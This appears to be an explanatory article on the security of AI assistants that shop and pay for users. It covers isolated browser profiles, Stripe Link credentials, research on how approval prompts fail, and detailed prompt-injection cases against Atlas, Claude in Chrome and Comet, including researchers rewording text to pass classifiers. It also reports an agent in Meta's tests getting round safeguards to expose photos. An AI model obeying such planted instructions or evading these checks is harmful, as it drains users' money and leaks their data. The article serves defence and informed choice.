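With the everyday profile, the user could lose more than 35 times the card's limit. This worst-case figure doesn't measure how likely the loss is. It isn't a strict maximum, because the agent could make several bookings or agree to the plumber's quote.

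Even with a separate browser, an assistant that reads the user's main inbox may be able to reset the marketplace password and use the debit card and store credit there. That adds $2,460 and brings the total to $2,900.

### Separating the assistant from the user's accounts

The first step is to create a new browser profile, with its own cookies and no existing sign-ins. Anthropic recommends using one without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The Brave browser automatically creates a separate profile for its agent, so that a manipulated agent can't use the accounts open in the user's main profile. The new profile should stay signed out of the user's own Google account, because signing in can let Chrome copy saved passwords and cards into it.

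A signed-out browser is less convenient for the user. According to Crossmint, a company that builds checkouts for agents, it lacks saved addresses, saved payment methods, member prices and any basket the user has already filled. The user may also have to supply a one-time code at every login. Crossmint solves this by saving the signed-in state for later purchases, which brings back some of the exposure. In *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, Copes suggests a compromise, a browser profile with only the accounts the agent needs. For the three errands, that profile might hold only the registrar and railway accounts, with no card saved at either.

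A remote browser offers similar separation at first, but sign-ins can accumulate there. Since August 2026, users of ChatGPT's paid cloud browser have been able to sign in to sites through it, and they may stay signed in after the task ends, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. To end these sessions, the user has to clear them in the cloud browser's settings and then sign in again next time. Google's assistant can move between Chrome and a remote browser, so it may carry on in the remote browser after the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in the assistant's own text box.

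A browser profile may not be enough protection with a program such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer. If the program can read the disk, it may find keys and passwords stored outside the browser, as Codex did. A separate computer, or a separate user account without access to the owner's files, keeps more of them out of the program's reach but takes longer to set up.

The next step is to remove payment methods the assistant could still reach. In Chrome, the user can turn off pay-later offers under "Pay over time", according to Google, and can remove linked lenders on the Google Wallet website. The user has to delete saved cards from each shop account separately, and then type in a card number when shopping at those sites without the assistant. The user should also not give the assistant any connector that can raise card limits, and should create new cards by hand.

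Giving the assistant a separate email address keeps it from seeing most password resets. The user's own accounts stay registered to the main address, and the user forwards only what an errand requires, such as the renewal notice or the sister's new address. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wanted the assistant mainly to manage email, because it can no longer search old messages or spot a bill by itself. Read-only access to the main inbox is a poor compromise because the assistant can still read reset codes. Fowler describes one person's stricter version, in which the agent reads email but has no internet connection and writes draft replies to a text file for the user to review. This prevents the agent from using a reset code, but also from buying a train ticket.

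Whichever address the assistant uses, alerts about card payments and new sign-ins should go to the user's phone or to an inbox the assistant can't open. Wang and colleagues give websites similar advice, because someone who controls the channel that receives a warning can delete it.

Two-factor login protects the accounts that remain. A code from an app on a phone the assistant can't reach is better than a code sent by email or text, though the user has to be available to enter it. Some password managers can also ask the user to approve each login. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for browser use AI agents* describes these prompts and a rule that limits the assistant to the passwords its task requires. These measures protect the password, but once the user approves a login, the assistant can use any payment method saved in the account.

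None of these steps lowers the bill for the model, but the user can do that by loading a small prepaid balance, turning off automatic top-ups and keeping other access keys out of the assistant's folders. Reducing the credit from $100 to $20 cuts exposure in the example from $440 to $360, but the assistant may stop halfway through an errand when the credit runs out.

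## One-time card details and purchase approvals

A one-time credential is a safer way for an assistant with a clean browser profile to pay than the user's own card number, which stays valid for years. The credential works for a single purchase, which the user must approve first. This approval protects the user less than it seems to, because the assistant writes most of what the user reads before deciding.

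### Why the agent should not see the real card number

An AI model works from its context, the text and images that software sends it at each step. The context includes the user's request, the pages the agent has opened and the output of any program it has run. If a program prints a card number, the number enters the context and the model's provider receives it. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, warns that card details can then persist in transcripts and application logs. Deleting the conversation may not delete those copies. An outsider might also trick the agent into repeating the number. Anyone who obtains an ordinary card number can try it at any shop until the user replaces the card.

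Stripe's Link wallet hides the user's real card or bank number from the agent and issues a one-time number instead. By default, the output omits the one-time number too. A developer can have it written to a file that only one account on the computer can open, while the agent sees just the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date. An agent that can read files may still be able to open this file, and an agent that fills in the checkout form itself has to read the number. If the number leaks, the damage is limited because it works only once and only for about the amount the user approved.

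Meta's Muse, a personal assistant launched in September 2026, can use passwords and payment details that Meta keeps in secure storage without seeing them, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Muse runs on an isolated computer in the cloud, and a separate agent, Sentinel, reviews its actions before they reach the internet. Tom's Guide also cites a Reuters report on Meta's internal tests, in which an employee asked the assistant to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The employee said the assistant got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos.

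### From permission to payment

Stripe opened Link to agents in April 2026. By October, about 200 agents were using it, including Muse and Grok Bot, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*. Stripe's guide lists the service as available to customers in the United States and Canada, while Link's FAQ also lists Mexico, Japan and Singapore.

To give the agent permission to request money, the user signs in to Link from the assistant's app, provides identification and a payment method, and sets up a passkey, a sign-in key that the user unlocks with their face or fingerprint. The agent can't spend any money at this stage.

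When the user asks the agent to buy a birthday present, the agent takes the item to the checkout, works out how the shop accepts payment and sends Link a spend request. The request states the amount and gives a reason of at least 100 characters. Stripe advises developers to attach an idempotency key, a label unique to that purchase. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the request with the same label, Link returns the original request instead of creating another, which reduces the risk of buying the present twice.

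The user then gets a notification and must approve or refuse the purchase within a time limit, which the FAQ gives as 30 minutes in one answer and ten in another. If the user doesn't answer, the request expires and no money moves. Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting after ten minutes unless the developer changes the setting, so an approval after 15 minutes may be too late for the agent to continue. For approval, Link accepts only a face, fingerprint or passkey check, so that an agent can't approve its own request with a password it has found.

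After the user approves a purchase, Link places a hold on the user's card for the requested amount and gives the agent a one-time credential to pay with. The bank may still ask the user for an extra security check, and some shops block automated buyers. Link warns that an approved request doesn't guarantee a completed order. If the agent reports a failure, the user should look at the shop's order history before approving the same purchase again.

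### Virtual cards and tokens

Link issues three kinds of credential, and the agent chooses one according to what the shop accepts.

| | Virtual card | Shared payment token | Link Pay Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Shops with an ordinary card form | Sellers whose software accepts these tokens directly | Stripe checkouts that support Link |
| What the agent does | Enters the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address | Sends the token to the seller's software | Puts the token in a field on the checkout page, which fills in the payment and address details |
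| Who identifies the seller | The agent, by name and web address | Link | Link |

The virtual card works at the most shops because it looks like any other card to them. In Stripe's example it stays valid for 12 hours, while a Link Pay Token lasts at most 30 minutes.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. To request a Link Pay Token, the agent copies the shop's Stripe account number from the checkout page, and Link looks up the business behind that account. A fake shop using a famous name should therefore appear on the approval screen under the name on its Stripe account. The lookup identifies who will receive the money, but it doesn't show whether that business is honest.

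With a virtual card, the agent supplies the seller's name and address itself. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Link can restrict a credential by amount, currency and merchant. But if a fake shop has fooled the agent, a merchant restriction based on what the agent entered would tie the card to that shop.

Users rarely get to choose between direct checkout and a single-use card. According to Stripe's announcement of the Muse partnership, Muse can check out directly at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and it gets a single-use card for the rest. A small shop selling handmade vases could easily be one where Muse needs the card.

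### Why a higher price needs a new approval

Stripe notes that some shops reveal delivery costs or tax only after the buyer has entered card details, so the agent can't always know the final price in advance. If the user approves $50 for the present and the checkout then adds $6 for delivery, the agent has to change the request to $56 and ask the user again. If the user agrees, Link raises the amount the card covers. Sometimes Link can't do this. The original $50 approval then still stands, and the agent can cancel it and start again.

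Without the second approval, the first would offer little protection, because an agent could get a quick yes for $5 and then raise the amount to $150.

The agent can avoid a second prompt by asking for a little more at the start. A request for $60 would cover the delivery charge, and the user would pay only the final $56. But the request would also let the agent add $4 of gift wrapping without asking, which most people would probably accept for a present. The price of the domain renewal is known, so that request should match it exactly.

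The agent cannot request more than the approved amount, but shops can sometimes collect more than the card issuer authorised. Link tells users to contact its support team if that happens.

### What the user approves

Link's FAQ describes the user's decision as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount". The user is responsible for the purchase even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them.

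The approval screen can list each item with its price, quantity and picture, followed by delivery, tax and the total, but the agent supplies all of these details. The agent also writes the reason for the purchase, which Stripe's guide describes as what the customer reads when deciding whether to approve. The seller's identity comes from an independent source only when the agent uses a token. The user can rely on the amount more than on the agent's other details because Link ties the credential to it.

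A planted review could exploit this by persuading the agent that a poorly made vase is the best in its price range. The agent might then write, "Ceramic vase for your sister's birthday, top-rated by buyers, within your $50 budget and in stock for delivery by Friday." The agent could believe all of this, and the user would see no sign that the recommendation came from an attacker.

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer, itself an AI model, sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. On a test of 52 real cases of overreach, the reviewer also did worse when it could see the explanations and the material the agent had read. By contrast,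 the agent's explanation is the main thing a Link user sees on the screen.

The user remembers what they asked for, so they can catch the agent buying a vase instead of a scarf. That doesn't help against the planted review, because the action the user sees may not contain the information needed to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out about agents in general. The paper also cites research on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the agent carries out another.

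A user who doubts a purchase can find the shop's page without using the agent's link and check the item, price and seller there. That takes a minute or two, which is reasonable for a $90 train ticket but defeats the purpose of an assistant if every purchase needs checking.

### How carefully people review

The largest body of evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code used to ask before it ran most commands, and Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

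To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

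Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. A shopping prompt is also easier to understand than a computer command. The decline over a session is still a concern for anyone whose assistant asks permission for every email, calendar entry and purchase, because a request to spend $90 may come after dozens of trivial ones.

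*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something much closer to a personal assistant. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

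One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Twelve accepted the insurance and 11 the lounge pass, neither of which they had requested, so they approved about a third of the prompts for these purchases. In a second group of 44, an AI model let routine actions through and passed the rest to the user. People in this group saw ten prompts each, compared with 18 in the first group, but accepted 39 of 88 prompts for the two purchases (44%). The remaining 35 people set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. Those who had chosen "ask" for spending accepted 38 of 62 prompts (61%).

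No real money was at stake, which may have made people more generous. The third group's figure is also hard to compare with the others because it excludes participants whose rules had already determined the outcome. But fatigue can't explain much of the first group's result, because the whole session had only 18 prompts, which took participants about eight seconds each. More likely, the extras seemed sensible, such as travel insurance for a trip or gift wrapping for a present. When a prompt describes a plausible purchase, users have little reason to remember that they never asked for it.

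Approval also blocked some useful work. The group that reviewed everything completed 94% of the actions the task required and refused the other 6%.

When prompts become a nuisance, many people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for them to judge the action. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit more than growing trust, so an assistant shouldn't treat 20 approvals in a row as a reason to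 stop asking.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command does, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of care. Still, they are a reason to think the agent could handle the present better by showing three options and asking the user to pick one before it goes to the checkout. The later prompt would then only have to confirm the price.

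### What shoppers want and what they can now get

Most shoppers say they want the final decision. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey of people in the United States and Britain who buy fashion items. Only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Price-drop alerts and comparisons between shops were more popular, each chosen by 35%. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned the survey, and Sataua gives no sample size. Because fashion is a matter of taste, the same people might be happier to delegate a more routine purchase, such as a domain renewal.

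Yan's participants had similar preferences. Of the 35 who wrote rules, 31 chose "ask" as their rule for spending money. Many then approved purchases they hadn't requested, so people who want to be asked don't always review purchases carefully.

Hill's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* describes a survey of 394 Link customers, which found that half used AI for shopping research at least monthly. These customers already use a digital wallet, so they are probably keener on such tools than most shoppers. Using AI for research also doesn't commit them to buying anything.

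Users can nevertheless give an agent a budget to spend unattended. They could already do this with an ordinary virtual card with a limit. In June 2026 Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, announced a Visa-based card for agents with budgets, limits per purchase and merchant restrictions, according to The Block's *Alchemy unveils Visa-powered virtual payment card for AI agents*. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that Mastercard followed in September with an option developed with Alchemy. Sataua describes the Mastercard option as a virtual card that an agent can use without checking in before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the shops or require approval.

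Link is less clear about whether users must approve every purchase. At the April launch, Hill wrote that a person had to review every request, and that Stripe planned to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent could act alone. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*, an undated product page, now invites users to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But according to the FAQ, Link still requires a face or fingerprint check for each purchase. Stripe's developer guide mentions daily and 30-day spending limits, but these don't replace the approval. Until Link's instructions are consistent, a user should expect to approve each purchase and shouldn't rely on Link for an errand that has to run overnight.

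Muse also asks the user to approve every purchase. The user approves the total in the same chat window where the agent has just recommended the item.

### Every purchase, a threshold or a budget

The table compares how many approval prompts each approach requires for the three errands on the $200 card, at $20, $50 and $90. The last column shows the most the agent could spend without review if it went wrong, excluding any extra that a shop collects after authorisation.

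| Rule | Prompts | Unreviewed spending if all goes well | Most the agent could spend unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every purchase | 3 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve purchases above $25 | 2 | $20 | $200 |
| Approve purchases above $60 | 1 | $70 | $200 |
| Approve one monthly budget of $200 | 1 | $160 | $200 |
| Approve everything except renewals on a separate $22 card locked to the registrar | 2 | $20 | $22 |

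Like a limit per purchase, a threshold doesn't cap the total, so on its own it leaves as much money at risk as a budget does. With a $25 threshold, a faulty agent could make eight purchases of $25 and empty the card without a prompt. An outsider who had learned the threshold could do the same on purpose. A second limit, on the total the agent can spend without review, would fix this. If that limit were $40 a month, the amount at risk would fall from $200 to $40, and the three errands would still need only two prompts.

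Price is also a poor way to decide which purchases need a person's attention. Under the $25 threshold, a forged renewal notice for $20 would be paid without approval, even though the renewal is the most likely of the three errands to involve fraud. The last rule in the table prevents this because the card works only at the user's real registrar, and it requires no more prompts than the $25 threshold.

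Rules about types of action, such as "never spend money", have a different weakness, which is that software has to recognise which actions belong to each type. Yan built a prototype that used an AI model to sort agents' tools by their consequences. In simulations of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. A card issuer can compare a charge with a dollar limit without interpreting anything.

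At three purchases a month, these rules differ by one or two prompts, and approving every purchase takes perhaps a minute. A household that lets an assistant buy groceries, refills and small gifts might face 40 prompts a month, and the user may start approving them without reading. That household would do better to let the assistant make routine purchases from known shops without approval, within a small separate budget, so that prompts are rare enough to get the user's attention.

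## Hidden instructions in email, calendar invitations and web pages

An outsider may be able to take an assistant's money without stealing the card number, by putting a prompt injection in an email, an invitation or a product review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the attack as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, as a personal assistant with a payment card can.

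### Why an agent follows a stranger's text

A model receives everything in its context, from the user's request to a stranger's email, as one long sequence. Labels mark where each part begins, and AI companies train their models to put the user's wishes first. But nothing outside the model enforces that priority. The model has to infer whose instructions to follow from the same sequence that contains the attacker's words, and it can get this wrong.

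Suppose the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox and renew the web domain if it is due. The registrar has emailed customers to tell them to sign in and renew by the 12th, and the user's sister has emailed to ask for parcels to go to her office. The assistant should take account of both. A stranger has also sent an email telling any assistant that reads it to pay an overdue invoice first. If the assistant ignored every instruction in an email, it would be safe from the stranger but would miss the deadline and send the sister's parcels to the wrong address. It therefore has to judge which instructions fit the user's request, and a skilled attacker can write one that seems to fit.

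The security company Zenity calls this "intent collision". The agent merges the user's request and the attacker's text into a single plan, then carries it out with the user's accounts. The user may have no chance to notice the attacker's text, as in Anthropic's example of an email with instructions in white letters on a white background.

Models resist attempts to override their rules much better when those attempts come from the user than when they come from outside text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack was in the user's own message, and an average of 3.77% of the time when it was in an email, web page, file or other fetched material.

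### Who can reach the agent

Anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to an assistant that reads the inbox. A calendar invitation can arrive the same way, and its title and description may stay in the calendar until the agent next checks the user's week. On the web, the attacker doesn't need an address, because text posted once in a comment or product listing can affect every agent that reads it.

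Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading or acting on another. This policy doesn't confine an agent that works across all the open tabs and is signed in wherever the user is, so a comment on a social network can lead it to act on a shop's site. University of Washington researchers tested this weakness on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. Their attack made one website take information from another on the same page, as if an advertisement beside an inbox could read the emails. They found conditions that would allow similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet browser. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

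### Attacks that reached a shop and an inbox

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented the demonstrations most relevant to an assistant that makes payments. It calls this family of weaknesses PleaseFix. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists five affected products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot Edge. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and announced a $125 million funding round the same week, so it benefits financially when people worry about these attacks. But it also published detailed accounts of the attacks, including the points where they failed.

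Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes the shopping attack, in which a user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A comment planted in the thread sends the agent to the researchers' site, where instructions send it on to Amazon, where the user is signed in. The agent filled a basket and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own, but it stopped at the final purchase button every time because OpenAI had blocked that click in the software itself. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get past the block and failed.

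The order went through anyway. Atlas placed it through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, which treated the request as coming from the customer. Amazon charged the victim's card on file, which a virtual card's limit doesn't cover.

The researchers got past Atlas's other defences by reworking their text. Most of these defences were classifiers, programs that estimate whether a page or an action looks malicious. The researchers also got round the rule that the agent must ask before sending a message, which was only an instruction to the model. In a second demonstration, Atlas sent phishing messages to all of the victim's WhatsApp contacts.

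In the attack on Claude, the user asked for a summary of recent emails and got one, but the agent also followed instructions hidden in one of the emails. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the researchers copied the inbox, gave themselves access to every file in the user's Google Drive, and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, but did not move any money. Setting Claude to ask before acting did not prevent the attack, and in the Google Drive version the user approved a plan that looked reasonable.

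Zenity staged these attacks on its own test victims and gives no success rates, so the tests show that an attack can work but not how often it would.

VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor also used instructions hidden in a document to steal confidential files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, thought it unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers. The advice also seems hard to follow when, as in the email attack on Claude, the assistant returns exactly the summary the user asked for.

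### An invitation that opened the password manager

In March, SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) covered Zenity's first PleaseFix report, which concerned the Comet browser. Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details 'PleaseFix' Flaws in Agentic Browsers* describes how a malicious invitation, once the user had accepted it, could lead the agent to browse folders on the user's computer, read files and send their contents out. In a separate technique, the agent could change 1Password's settings or extract secrets if the user had installed the password manager in the browser and left it unlocked. 1Password itself had no flaw, because the agent was using access that the user already had.

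For an attacker who wants money, a password manager is a better target than a single shop, since it may hold the sign-ins for all the user's shops and banks. Calendar invitations also give an attacker more than one chance. The agent may read an email only once, but it may reread an invitation each time it checks the week's calendar. A model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way, so a hidden instruction that fails the first time may work later.

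### What the companies fixed

On 22 October 2025, Zenity told Perplexity about the calendar attack, and Perplexity later fixed the vulnerability. 1Password published advice on safer settings. OpenAI received the Atlas findings on 11 January 2026. It replied on 17 February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments", but issued no patch.

Anthropic received two reports, on 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. HackerOne closed the second as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January, the first was closed as "informative", a label for reports that require no immediate fix, and Anthropic said the second was not eligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that there was still no patch for the attacks on Claude and Atlas. CTech found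 that some of the companies behind the five products had issued fixes, while others said the behaviour was intended.

Anthropic did patch a different flaw in the same extension, which was caused by a programming error. Researchers at the security firm Koi had found that a malicious website could insert requests into Claude without the user clicking anything, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Prompt injection in general has no single error to correct, because it comes from the agent's ability to read text and act on it, which is also what makes the agent useful.

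Companies try to lower the success rate instead. Anthropic trains its models on simulated attacks and scans incoming text for suspicious instructions. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode, meant to keep the user attentive while the agent is on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

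### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate can count attempts or scenarios. A scenario is one test situation, such as an agent sorting a particular inbox, and it counts as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. The same test can so produce a low rate per attempt and a high rate per scenario. The table gives Anthropic's results. Anthropic doesn't specify the setting for the first row, but the models in the other rows used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

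| Date | Model and setting | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome | 100 per scenario | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 per scenario | 78.6% of scenarios | 57.1% of scenarios |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, browser | 10 on each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% of attempts, 81 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 scenario |
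| July 2026 | Mythos 5, browser | 10 on each of 129 scenarios | 29.7% of attempts, 71 scenarios | No successes |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, browser | 10 on each of 129 scenarios | 3.7% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 on each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |

The rows from different dates don't form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the tests. Opus 4.8 did worse without safeguards in 2026 than Opus 4.5 had in 2025, but it faced different attacks. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8.

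The safeguards also improved. In 2025, the original set for Claude for Chrome reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new set reduced it to 1.4%. The safeguard in the 2026 browser test was auto mode. In that test, it scanned incoming text and automatically reviewed the agent's actions, so an attack had to get past both checks.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, failed on only 0.93% of browser attempts without safeguards, far fewer than Mythos 5. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are the same model with different restrictions (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Mythos result also matters to people who use Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Opus 5 figures may not apply to that model or to other companies'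 newer models.

The security firm Gray Swan worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers to build a test that allows some comparison between companies. It has 28 scenarios, and the harms they cover include unintended payments. Anthropic ran it with 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models in a public competition.

| Model | One attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
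|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. That makes Claude's lead more impressive, although Anthropic also chose which attacks to include. OpenAI's own test ranked its three models in the opposite order from Anthropic's, with Luna the hardest to fool at 2.94% and Sol the easiest at 3.77%. So a model's rank on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

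### What repeated attempts do to the odds

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success, because an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface, where the agent looks at the screen and clicks as a person would. By the formula, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 85% by the tenth attempt and be almost 100% by the 200th, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 attempts.

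The formula fails because some scenarios are much weaker than others. The later version of this test had 14 scenarios. If the February version did too, 78.6% means that 11 of them broke and three withstood all 200 attempts. Adding safeguards would have saved only three more. If scenario *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ, the average over *N* scenarios is

1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

This rises quickly while the weak scenarios break, then levels off, because more attempts do little against the strong ones.

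Opus 5 shows the same pattern in the browser. Attacks succeeded in about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.7%), all in 11 scenarios. Within those scenarios, about four attempts in ten succeeded. If the successes had been spread evenly, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one.

The average may therefore not match any user's actual risk. An assistant might almost always resist planted reviews while shopping but be easy to fool with a fake renewal notice.

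An attacker can also try many people once instead of one person many times. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, one email to each of 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times. That is the success rate of Gray Swan's strong attacks against Opus 5 without added safeguards, so a crude mass email should succeed much less often. But an attacker who has a good email can send it to many people for almost nothing, and each recipient would see only one attempt.

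### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case from Anthropic's results. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Auto mode also cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually resistant model. Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the scenarios and try repeatedly. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target's system works and risk detection with each attempt.

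That last argument is weaker for consumer products. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant as the victim and test emails privately until one works. The victim's inbox and settings will differ, but the model and its safeguards may be the same.

The zero result applies only to the browser with auto mode switched on. In the graphical interface, Opus 5 still failed in one of 14 scenarios with safeguards. With safeguards, it also failed in 4 of 40 in a test of programming tasks, which matters for an assistant such as OpenClaw that can run programs. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

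Real attackers look for whatever the test left out, so their attacks aren't a random sample. Anthropic warns that a fixed collection of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, get past protections against prompt injection. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks are a fixed collection. Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive, but doesn't say whether the attackers could revise their text after auto mode had blocked it. For earlier releases, it also invited outsiders to attack the latest model for rewards. It was still setting up that contest for Opus 5 when it published the July results.

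In their work on Atlas, Zenity's researchers adapted to several classifiers by finding out what each one missed and rewriting their text until it passed. Auto mode also relies on classifiers. Zenity told Anthropic about its Claude attacks six months before Opus 5 came out, so those attacks don't disprove the later results. But Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted, and neither company has published a test of the same attack against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

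The progress is large enough to affect which assistant a user should choose. The evidence for Claude's browser assistant with auto mode is much stronger than it was for the same assistant a year earlier, or than it is for GPT-5.6 on Gray Swan's test. But it doesn't justify giving any assistant access to a full bank account, because a lower attack success rate makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the amount that could be stolen. Zenity recommends fixed limits in the software, like the one that stopped Atlas at the purchase button, and giving the assistant only the access its task requires.

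## Keeping untrusted text away from the power to pay

Nobody can promise that an agent will never obey a hidden instruction, so a careful designer assumes that it eventually will and works out what the surrounding software can still guarantee. In Zenity's attack on the Atlas browser, the block on the purchase button held because it was ordinary code, which no wording could change, but the agent placed the order another way. A guarantee therefore has to come from code that outside text can't influence, and that code has to cover every way the agent can spend money.

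A valid card number doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a credential can let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

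- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must add another reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context.

The rule works because a serious attack usually needs all three properties. The agent has to read the attacker's text, have access to something valuable and be able to act on the attacker's instructions. Meta's example is a spam email that tells an email agent to forward the user's inbox. The developer can stop this by letting the agent read emails only from trusted senders, by giving it no private data, or by having a person check each message to a new recipient.

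A personal assistant with a card has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails and shop pages, has access to the user's inbox and card, and can place orders. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant. It searches the web and has access to the user's details, so a person has to confirm every reservation or deposit. The assistant may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, because an address it writes itself could carry stolen data.

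Some errands need fewer properties. The assistant can renew the domain, for example, in a session that opens the registrar's site but never the inbox. Buying the present is harder. The assistant could search the shops in one session, without access to the inbox or the card, and pay in a second. But the second session has to buy the item chosen in the first, and a planted review may have influenced that choice.

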